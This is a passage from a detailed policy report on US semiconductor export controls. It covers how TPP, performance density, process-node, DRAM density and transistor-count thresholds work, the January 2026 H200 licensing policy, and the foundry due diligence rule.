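where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 follows the industry's data sheets, which count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually skip MacTOPS and multiply the advertised rate by the bit length.

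Several further rules settle which figure to use:

- The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and these operations count as 16-bit.
- A chip that handles several bit lengths takes the highest TPP that any of them gives.
- The rate is the theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.
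- If the chip can speed up its work by skipping zeros, a technique known as sparsity, the exporter uses the rate without it.

The last rule matters because NVIDIA's data sheets often lead with the rate for sparse calculations, which is twice as high.

The H100's final 16-bit rate without sparsity is about 989.5 trillion operations a second, slightly below the 1,000 trillion NVIDIA first announced. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length is meant to have this effect. Without it, a company could double its chip's score by advertising a shorter number format, and regulators would have to choose which format to compare. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

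The cancellation works only when halving the bit length exactly doubles the speed. The H100 is much slower at 64 bits than that pattern predicts, performing about 67 trillion operations a second for a score of only 4,288. Since TPP uses a chip's highest score, a chip designed for 64-bit simulation and one designed for 8-bit AI work can have the same TPP without being equally useful for AI.

TPP is also a theoretical maximum that no chip sustains in practice. In its calculations for general-purpose processors, CSET lists the assumptions behind such a maximum: good cooling, data already in the processor's registers, operations that never depend on one another, and no delay from memory. A legal threshold based on this maximum spares exporters from having to agree on a test program and how to run it, but two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently on an actual model.

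The thresholds remained hard to apply to programmable chips. One commenter pointed out that these chips cannot calculate anything until a customer configures them, and suggested borrowing measures from the older entries for such chips. BIS answered that the rewritten text solved the problem, and its notes state that 3A090 covers field-programmable devices. The exporter of an unconfigured chip still has to decide what peak rate it could theoretically reach.

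### Performance density and the two tiers

If the controls used only TPP, a buyer who could not import one powerful chip could import several weaker ones and connect them to match its performance. BIS added performance density to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

The revised 3A090 has two tiers for processors. Its stricter tier, 3A090.a, covers the chips that worry BIS most, and 3A090.b covers less powerful chips that a well-resourced developer could still use to train large AI systems. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the conditions in any row for that tier:

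| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | At least 2,400 but below 4,800 | At least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | At least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

The slower a chip is, the higher its performance density has to be before the controls apply. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a performance density of 6.7 on a 300 mm² die, which puts it in the stricter tier. On a 500 mm² die, its performance density is 4.0 and it falls in the lower tier. On a 700 mm² die, its performance density is 2.9 and it falls outside both tiers. Extra silicon area can therefore change a chip's legal status without changing its performance.

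The density limit would still cover the A100's circuits if NVIDIA split them evenly among three smaller chips, but not among four. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm², which gives a performance density of 6.04. Each of the three chips would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but on about 275 mm² its performance density would still be 6.04, so it would fall under 3A090.a.2. With four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248, and neither tier would apply because both start at 1,600.

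A buyer can still combine very small chips under the density limit, but has to use more of them. The extra chips need more boards and cables, and more time is lost exchanging data. A lower floor would have closed more of the gap, but it would also have covered more of the modest chips in ordinary equipment.

The figure of 5.92 is the performance density of a chip that reaches a TPP of exactly 4,800 on a die of about 811 mm², not far below the largest a lithography machine can print. BIS may have chosen it with such a chip in mind. Any chip with a TPP from 1,600 to 4,800 and at least this density would reach 4,800 if it were enlarged to that size at the same density.

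BIS treated chips not intended for data centres more leniently. 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets it for data centres. BIS said it wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer chips as they improved. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays under 3A090, but the 2023 rule created a licence exception for it called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which also covers data-centre chips in the lower tier. To use NAC for a shipment to China, the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days for a response. The exception does not cover military users.

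Manufacturers again adapted their products. CSET lists the H20, the L20 and the GeForce RTX 4090D, a gaming card, among the chips that NVIDIA made by cutting down more powerful ones. Intel made China versions of its own AI processors in the same way.

### Which silicon counts towards the area

Performance density divides TPP by "applicable die area", and that term has a narrow meaning. It covers all the area, in square millimetres, of logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. The H100 has one such die, of 814 mm², so its performance density is

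15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The five stacks of HBM beside the processor do not count because they are memory dies. Everything on a qualifying logic die counts, including on-chip memory, input and output circuits and any part the manufacturer has switched off. If a package has several logic dies, the exporter adds up their full areas. On a plain reading, this includes dies stacked on top of each other, so the total can exceed the area they occupy in the package.

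The non-planar condition is probably meant to prevent padding. Silicon made with decades-old planar processes is much cheaper per square millimetre than silicon made with a modern one. If every logic die counted, a company could cheaply lower a package's performance density by adding large planar dies that do almost nothing. Under the condition, a company that wants more applicable area has to pay for more advanced silicon.

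So a rule about performance also depends on how a factory makes its transistors. The exporter has to know which dies in a package qualify, and a data sheet may not include this. Die areas can also be hard to find. CSET could not calculate performance density for some chips it studied because it lacked their die areas.

The condition is a yes-or-no test, so a square millimetre of TSMC's 16 nm process, its first with non-planar transistors, counts as much as a square millimetre of its 2 nm process, which holds several times as many transistors. The definition also leaves a gap for chips made entirely with planar transistors. Such a chip has an applicable area of zero and therefore no meaningful performance density, so apparently only paragraph a.1 could apply to it. This gap probably matters little, since few chips from such old processes have a TPP of 1,600 or more.

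### Arithmetic per area is not transistors per area

Performance density is an amount of weighted arithmetic per second per square millimetre, and it involves no count of transistors. For a chip with a single applicable die, one equation connects it to transistor density:

performance density = transistor density × TPP per transistor

From the A100 to the H100, transistor density rose by a factor of 1.5, and TPP per billion transistors rose from 92 to 198, a factor of about 2.15. Together these increases raised performance density from 6.04 to 19.4, a factor of 3.2. Better manufacturing therefore accounts for less than half of the rise, even on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. Most of the rise came from how NVIDIA used the transistors, such as by making each processing block multiply faster.

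Performance density can also change while transistor density stays fixed. The plug-in version of the H100 uses the same die as the main version but has fewer active processing blocks. The transistors in the disabled blocks remain on the die but do no arithmetic. At NVIDIA's preliminary rate of 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the plug-in version has a TPP of 12,800 and a performance density of 15.7.

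A regulator could not use performance density to judge a factory, because it also depends on the chip's design. A company could use the world's best process to make a die full of on-chip memory, and its performance density would be low because memory cells do no multiplication. A high figure is somewhat more informative, since it would be hard to reach with an old process, but it still depends on the designer's skill as well as the factory's.

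The same control-list entry also sets a density threshold for memory, which does not involve transistors either. Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM sold separately from a processor if its "memory bandwidth density" exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per mm². The area is that of the memory stack or its package, so a 110 mm² stack exceeds the limit if it delivers more than 220 gigabytes a second. The paragraph does not cover HBM that already shares a package with a processor if the component's main function is processing.

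### The general-purpose processors caught by the thresholds

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, runs the operating system and most ordinary software. In a typical AI server, it coordinates four or more AI chips, which do the heavy arithmetic. BIS did not include CPUs among its examples of chips covered by 3A090, but it did name them in a separate, weaker control that it updated at the same time. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to restrict CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years.

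Some processors reached the thresholds anyway. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 may need a full licence for China. Another 13, all from Intel's Xeon line for data centres, appeared to qualify for the NAC exception. CPU makers have added circuits that multiply tables of numbers directly, because moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip takes time and writing software for both is harder than writing it for one. Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons with these circuits as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models.

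The exemption for chips outside data centres does not apply to the Xeons, because Intel sells them for data centres. As with the limits of the 1990s, a fixed threshold has gradually come to cover products that nobody had in mind when setting it.

The definition of TPP is also unclear for CPUs. Their makers rarely publish a rate in trillions of operations per second, so CSET had to calculate it by multiplying the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed (cycles per second). A CPU's clock speed changes as it works, and BIS had not specified whether to use the guaranteed base speed or the higher "boost" speed.

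A large Xeon from this period might have 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its TPP would be 1,992 at a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second and 3,041 at a boost speed of 2.9 billion. With a performance density between 1.6 and 3.2, the processor would be outside 3A090 at the base speed but in the lower tier at the boost speed. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel published one, which suits a rule based on theoretical maximums, but an exporter could reasonably have used the base speed.

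Whether BIS should exempt CPUs is a harder question. CSET points out that an exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running AI models, which would let them reserve their scarce AI chips for training. But American designers could probably comply with the controls by disabling the matrix circuits, and Intel has disabled a feature on finished processors before. The controls might also encourage Chinese customers to switch to domestic CPUs, and China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023. Better guidance on calculating TPP would be useful under either policy.

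One commenter asked whether a network router containing a fast enough chip would fall under the rules, and BIS answered that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment. Another argued that a civilian product should not be controlled just because it contains a single 3A090 chip. BIS rejected that request because companies could otherwise export restricted chips by building them into larger products.

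### The H200 policy of January 2026

The thresholds in 3A090 determine whether a chip needs a licence. In January 2026, BIS set a separate, much higher threshold for deciding whether to grant one. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms. The January rule moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses nearly all applications, to case-by-case review.

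Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the figures for the two chips that BIS named, which fall below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth described earlier:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |

BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products. The MI325X is within 1% of the TPP limit, and NVIDIA's B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes a second, is well above both limits.

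The H200 shows why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted a limit on memory bandwidth. It has the same processor die and TPP as the H100, so TPP does not capture its advantage, which is faster and larger memory. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, explains that higher memory bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. BIS defined total memory bandwidth to include dynamic memory both inside and outside the package, so a manufacturer could not stay under the limit by moving some of the memory to the circuit board.

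The 2026 policy does not limit performance density. The H200's performance density of 19.4 is more than three times the limit in 3A090.a.2, yet the chip qualifies. In 2023, BIS used density to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The 2026 policy instead limits shipments directly, so the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. IAPS objects that even sales within this cap would greatly improve China's capabilities.

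The policy also changes how BIS verifies a chip's performance. Classification under 3A090 starts from the highest performance the manufacturer claims. Before a shipment to China under the new policy, an independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample and confirm that the chips do not exceed the TPP and memory bandwidth stated in the licence application. The laboratory also confirms the memory capacity and the "interconnect bandwidth", the total rate at which the chip exchanges data with components outside its package. Interconnect bandwidth is much like the transfer rate that BIS dropped from 3A090 in 2023, but the new policy sets no upper limit on it and only requires the applicant to report it.

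BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. It still presumes denial for a chip that goes to China directly from Taiwan or any other country, even if the same chip would qualify after passing through the United States. The applicant must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls again, mainly changing which destinations and users need a licence. It formally removed the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, which it had introduced in January 2025 and said in May 2025 it would not enforce. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. Neither the rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes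 new values for TPP or performance density, and the new limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies uses the existing tiers to identify the chips it covers.

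## Where do the rules use process node, and where do they use density?

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to finished chips. A factory has no TPP, so the US controls on chip factories depend on the kind of chips a factory makes. For logic chips, which do the processing, the test is the process node or the transistor structure. For DRAM, the main memory of computers and phones, BIS used a process node test in 2022 and switched to a density test in December 2024.

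The factories' suppliers have to apply these tests. A company needs a licence to send a machine, part or material under US jurisdiction to a plant in China or Macau if the plant produces "advanced-node integrated circuits" and will use the item to make chips. It also needs one if it doesn't know which node the plant uses. Packaging and testing don't count unless they change a chip's technology level.

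Suppliers often cannot tell what a plant makes. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, an October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), records one commenter's warning that a company in doubt would either abandon the sale or apply for a licence it might not need. Other commenters asked BIS to name the factories. BIS therefore published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) together with additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

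A list of named companies goes out of date when production moves to companies that aren't on it. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the Chinese government's direction. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already extended some of its controls on foreign-made equipment to any plant that makes advanced-node chips, whether or not its owner is on the list. How far these controls reach therefore depends heavily on the definition of an advanced-node chip.

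### The definition

In the version of January 2025, a chip is an advanced-node integrated circuit if it is one of the following:

- a logic chip with non-planar transistors, or from a process at the 16/14 nm node or below;
- a NAND flash chip, the kind that stores files in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 or more layers;
- a DRAM chip with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², a density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections running through the die.

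The flash test counts layers of memory cells instead of using a node or a density. Manufacturers add capacity to flash mainly by stacking more layers, so the layer count is a reasonable guide to how advanced the process is, and anyone with a cross-section of the chip can check it. One commenter saw no security reason to restrict flash factories, since flash is so widely available. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it chose 128 layers to separate memory that is easy to buy on the open market from the kinds that concerned it.

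The logic test originally used the term "technology node" without defining it. A commenter objected that the term has no consistent technical meaning, and added that techniques such as double patterning let a machine designed for larger features print smaller ones. BIS agreed and tied the term to a figure of industry node labels in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

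The choice of edition matters a great deal. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reports that the roadmap's 2020 edition put chips sold as "5 nm" at the 18 nm node. By that measure, the most advanced logic chips of 2020 would not have met a threshold of "16/14 nm or less".

In January 2025 BIS added a separate definition of "16/14 nanometer node", which refers to the same 2016 figure as the older one. The older definition applies only to the parts of the regulations on foreign-made goods and on end uses such as chip production, so BIS needed a new one for the foundry due diligence rule's presumption about advanced logic chips. The same boundary now determines which factories need a licence for their equipment and which chips fall under that presumption.

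### Why the logic test has two halves

The number is written "16/14" because TSMC called this generation of process 16 nm, while Intel and Samsung called it 14 nm. A test that relied on the name alone would let a factory avoid the controls by renaming its process. SMIC's recent processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, have no nanometre figure in their names.

A transistor's structure is much harder to disguise. In cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030, STEEL Team and colleagues found fins about 32 nm apart and more than nine times as tall as they were wide. A laboratory that sees those fins can classify N+3 as non-planar without knowing SMIC's name for it or measuring its density.

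The two halves usually agree, because most of the industry adopted fins at the 16/14 nm generation. Intel adopted them earlier, so its 22 nm process of 2011 counts as advanced despite its name. A planar process can also count as advanced if it has a small node number. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, announced a planar process called 12FDX in 2016. It limits leakage with a very thin film of silicon on an insulator, so it doesn't need fins. A process like that would count as advanced because of its "12 nm" label, whatever its density. STMicroelectronics and Samsung have developed an 18 nm process of the same planar type, which would fall outside both halves.

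Such cases probably matter little. Very few planar processes have names below 16 nm, and a broad definition does little harm if BIS can approve individual licences. A definition based only on transistor structure would be simpler, but a rival could avoid it by building a dense planar process.

### How DRAM went from a node to a density

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to the rest of the chip. The cells lie where two sets of wires, the wordlines and the bitlines, cross. The area of a cell is therefore the distance between wordlines multiplied by the distance between bitlines.

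The October 2022 rule covered DRAM with a "half-pitch" of 18 nm or less, but a commenter pointed out that it did not explain how to determine a chip's half-pitch. For a chip from CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, the result depends on which distance is measured. TechInsights analysed CXMT's G4 process in early 2025, and a post on SemiWiki gives the distances as 41.7 nm between wordlines, 47.9 nm between bitlines and 29.8 nm between the strips of silicon that hold the transistors. Half of each is 20.9, 24.0 and 14.9 nm, so only the last is below the limit. TechInsights put the feature size at 16.0 nm.

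CXMT apparently took advantage of the ambiguity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules* reports that the company began describing its 17 nm process as more like an 18.5 nm one, which would let it buy American equipment. This seems to be the process that preceded G4, which Li calls both 17 nm and 18 nm in an article for DIGITIMES Asia. If so, the same process has been labeled 17, 18 and 18.5 nm, and the 2022 rule covered it under only the first two labels.

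In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch limit with limits on cell area and density. It took them from the roadmap, which gave an 18 nm DRAM a cell area of 0.00194 µm² and a density of 0.288 gigabits per mm². The area is six times the square of 18 nm, a standard formula for an ideal compact cell. The density follows if such cells cover 60% of the die and the circuits that select and read them fill the rest.

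CXMT's chip was less compact than this model in both respects. Its cell measured 0.0020 µm², about 30% more than the formula gives for a 16 nm feature size. The chip holds 16 gigabits on 66.99 mm², and its cells cover about 51% of that area. As a result, memory that analysts called 16 nm fell outside limits meant to represent 18 nm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the figures six weeks later. It explained that the roadmap's definition came from "a theoretical model, rather than actual, physical characteristics", and that further analysis of DRAM production had shown the gap between the two. The new limits still described the 18 nm generation but were looser, so they covered more factories.

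| Date of rule | DRAM limit | CXMT's G4 chip |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Depends on the pitch: 14.9, 20.9 or 24.0 nm |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or density above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Outside, at 0.0020 µm² and 0.239 Gb/mm² |
| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², density above 0.20 Gb/mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias | Inside on both area and density |

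The new area limit probably also covers CXMT's previous generation. TechInsights found that G4 had reduced the cell by 20%, so the older cell must have been about 0.0025 µm², just under the limit. The change quickly led American equipment suppliers to begin withdrawing their staff from CXMT's factories in mid-February 2025, according to TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025), which concluded that the controls now covered every process at the company.

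The limit on HBM bandwidth density, in the same December document, had a firmer basis than the DRAM limits, which came from a model of products that nobody made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had compared the HBM limit with real products before publishing it, and noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that a designer could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

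A regulator can therefore write a density into law, but has to get the figure from measurements of actual chips. Density also depends on the product as well as the process. STEEL Team and colleagues examined phone memory that CXMT packaged in late 2025 and found dimensions consistent with about 0.3 gigabits per mm² for G4. That is a quarter denser than the earlier chip from the same process, and slightly above even the limit of December 2024. Cell area depends less on the product, which is a good reason to keep both tests.

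Stacking also raises a memory chip's legal density, which for a stack is the total capacity divided by the area the stack occupies. Four dies with 0.06 gigabits per mm² each are far below the limit individually, but stacked they reach 0.24 and exceed it. The limit on through-silicon vias can cover even a single die intended for stacking, since HBM depends on these connections. Both provisions suit BIS's aim of restricting HBM production, but they make the DRAM definition depend partly on packaging.

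### Why logic has no density test

A DRAM chip's capacity is part of its specification, so dividing that capacity by the die area gives the density. Logic chips have no equivalent figure, because companies count transistors differently and chips vary in their mix of circuits. A legal test of logic density would have to specify particular cells, as Bohr's formula does, and someone would have to measure them.

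The legal boundary also falls where a density limit would be hard to apply. TSMC's 16 nm process was only slightly denser than the planar process before it, so a density limit between them would leave almost no margin for differences in measurement. The two can be told apart immediately by their structure, because only the 16 nm process has transistors with fins.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants a test that companies can apply with what they already know. In its January 2025 rule, BIS described node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", fifteen months after agreeing that the term lacked a consistent meaning. These positions are compatible because a foundry always knows which of its own processes it used, even if an outsider cannot say what the name means. The rule uses logic density only to let foundries and packaging firms estimate a transistor count.

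An equipment supplier may learn from a factory's advertising that the factory makes non-planar transistors, but it is unlikely to learn the size of the factory's cells. Under a density test, suppliers would also have to find out this size, which some customers have reasons to conceal.

### Testing the idea on SMIC

SMIC's recent processes are the best argument for a logic density test, because the company has made considerable progress that the legal definition doesn't measure. Its 14 nm process, which also has fins, already met the definition, and each later process has met it in the same way.

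The dimensions in the table come from STEEL Team and colleagues, who also projected two future processes. Their densities follow Bohr's formula. The N+2 figure comes from applying the same formula to that process's gate pitch and cell height.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113.4 |
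| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | 163.6 |

The N+2 density figure assumes one inactive gate between neighbouring cells. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports the view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7, which uses two inactive gates. With two, N+2's density would be about 78 MTr/mm². The teardown supports the higher figure, since it puts the theoretical logic shrink from N+2 to N+3 at close to 19%, and the gate pitch and cell height alone account for 18%.

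Real circuits shrank by a similar amount. When Huawei moved one of its processor cores from N+2 to N+3 with almost no change in architecture, the core's area fell by about 22%, though some of that probably came from better layout. Standard-cell density is therefore informative about what SMIC can now make. A regulator who knew only that both processes belonged to the "7 nm class" would miss the improvement.

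Suppose the law set a limit of 100 MTr/mm². N+2 would fall below it and N+3 above. But SMIC could bring N+3 under the limit by making its cells 260 nm high instead of 228, which would reduce the density to 99.4 without replacing any machines. Foundries already sell taller cells because they are faster. To prevent such a workaround, the limit would have to apply to the densest cells a factory could make, and a chip on sale gives only a lower bound on that density. Intel's Panther Lake processors, for example, use wires 36 nm apart, although the 18A process supports 32 nm.

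The evidence also arrives late. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in December 2025, after Huawei had put the chip in a phone, and reserved its density comparisons for subscribers. STEEL Team and colleagues published their figure in June 2026. BIS has to decide on equipment licences before a factory uses the equipment, which can be years before outsiders can measure the result. The same delay affects DRAM limits, though a memory chip's density is far quicker to work out.

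Density also doesn't measure how well or how cheaply a factory works. SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6, although TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for some layers and SMIC has no EUV machines. SMIC instead uses older machines and many more steps. For its finest wires, it appears to print one coarse pattern and then turn each line into four through repeated coating and etching. N6's wires only require doubling the lines. SMIC's extra steps raise costs and leave more room for errors.

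The finished chip is also well behind its competitors. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while an Apple core designed for low power is 20% faster at integer arithmetic while drawing 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and from Apple's access to newer processes. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) concludes that density alone does not make a process competitive.

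Density is the better measure for a government that wants to follow SMIC's progress, because it has risen by roughly a fifth while the node label and the transistor structure have stayed the same. The existing test works better for deciding which factories may buy equipment, because BIS wants to restrict everything from the first FinFET generation onwards and doesn't need to rank the processes beyond that point.

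### Where other rules draw the line

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, uses an older node. Companies that take the money accept limits on expanding their factories in China and certain other countries for ten years, with an exception for "legacy" chips. For logic chips, Congress defined legacy as the 28 nm generation or older. In its 2023 rule, the Commerce Department interpreted this as a gate length of at least 28 nm in a planar transistor, and excluded non-planar chips from the exception.

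A planar 20 nm process is neither "legacy" under the American subsidy rule nor "advanced-node" under the American export rule. This gap makes sense because the subsidy rule limits what subsidised companies may build abroad, while the export rule is meant to stop a rival from obtaining technology. For memory, the 2023 subsidy rule used the same thresholds as the export controls of the time, an 18 nm half-pitch and 128 layers. BIS dropped the half-pitch threshold a year later.

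China adopted its own node thresholds in October 2025. Its Ministry of Commerce announced that it would review case by case rare-earth exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment to produce them. In November 2025 the ministry suspended the measure until 10 November 2026.

The Chinese threshold is only "14 nm", so on a literal reading a process sold as 16 nm would fall outside it, even though the two count as one generation under the American "16/14" threshold. The Chinese rule also has no separate test for non-planar transistors. A rare-earth exporter is several steps further from the factory than a seller of chipmaking machines, so it would have to rely largely on what its customer says about the node.

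## Why did the US foundry rule adopt a transistor count?

A foundry has no easy way to check a customer's claim that a chip's TPP is below the threshold in 3A090.

A foundry can't easily work out a chip's TPP from its design file, which gives the position of every strip of silicon, gate and wire on each layer. Engineers would have to find out which of the billions of transistors form multipliers, how many multiplications these complete in a clock cycle, and how many cycles the chip will run per second. The layout doesn't fix the clock speed, which the customer can choose later to suit the product's power supply and cooling. Contracts can also prohibit foundries from analysing confidential material such as design files, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in January 2025.

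### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since September 2020, when US rules cut it off from foundries that use American technology. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government. Reuters reported that TSMC had also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

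Reuters reported that in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. That order applied only to TSMC, but the foundry due diligence rule that followed in January 2025 applies to foundries and OSATs generally. In the same month BIS added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore.

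The rule describes the same pattern without mentioning this case. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the risk of designers misstating what their chips can do "is not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

### Red Flag 19

BIS had already given foundries a transistor count to watch for in October 2023, when it issued Red Flag 19. A "Red Flag" in BIS guidance is a warning sign that an exporter must investigate before shipping. This one covered any product that would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Such a product was very likely to need a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers left doubts, it had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

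The threshold was just low enough to cover NVIDIA's A100, which has 54.2 billion transistors and comes with HBM. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that it was too high, because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. For example, an 8% smaller version of the A100 with the same design would have had just under 50 billion transistors and a TPP of about 4,600. Its performance density would still have been 6.04, so it would have belonged to the stricter tier, 3A090.a, without triggering the flag. A chip of this design needs only about 17 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, where that tier begins.

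Packaging was another weakness. A customer could order dies with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors each and have an OSAT combine several in one package. HBM is also added only at the packaging stage, so a foundry that ships bare dies to another company may never see the HBM, one of the two features it was supposed to look for under the flag.

### What the January 2025 rule presumes

The new rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or OSAT that wants to export an advanced logic chip must now presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or uses non-planar transistors, which is the same boundary as in the factory controls. The presumption therefore applies to an ordinary phone processor as well as to an H100.

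ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out that the presumption about data centres matters because the licence requirement for 3A090.a exempts some chips made for other uses. Without this part of the presumption, a customer could have avoided the controls on a chip with a TPP below 4,800 by calling it a gaming or car chip.

Only foundries and OSATs have to make this presumption. A distributor that later exports the same chip still classifies it by TPP and performance density. As issued, the rule required a licence for every destination unless the foundry or OSAT could overcome the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 375 additional licence applications a year, because the rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

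### Trusted designers

A foundry can overcome the presumption with a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, if it comes from an "approved" or "authorised" designer. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most are large chip designers or technology firms such as NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Cerebras, but the list also includes Boeing and the arms maker Raytheon. A committee of US agencies vets each company's ownership, compliance record and history of buying advanced chips.

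Authorised designers don't need this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups that BIS considers low-risk, and neither they nor their ultimate parent can be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The reports list product names and quantities and include a questionnaire about whether the designer is a legitimate business, with warning signs such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

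BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to count as authorised, and would have lost the status 180 days after applying. A week before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. This gives designers more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the new date will remain authorised until the end of June 2027.

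Qualifying countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so the rule doesn't require a transistor count for most advanced chips. The chips' designers state a TPP, and BIS accepts that figure because it trusts the designers or can at least identify them.

### The 30 billion limit

The transistor count applies to chips from all other designers. If a foundry packages the chip itself at a site outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An OSAT can make the same attestation if it is on a second list of approved companies. That list initially had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also package chips.

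Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these two routes, according to the South Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Since November 2026, neither route has been open to designers from China and some other countries.

The limit applies to the package as a whole. The rule adds up the transistors of all the advanced logic dies inside it, which closes the gap that had let an OSAT combine dies from just below the old threshold. Memory dies don't add to the total, and neither do planar logic dies from older processes. HBM affects the result in another way, because packages without it qualify for a higher limit in certain years. The text sets that limit at 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and at 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, it produces an odd sequence:

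| Year in which the export is completed | Limit with HBM (billions) | Limit without HBM (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30 |
| 2029 or later | 30 | 40 |

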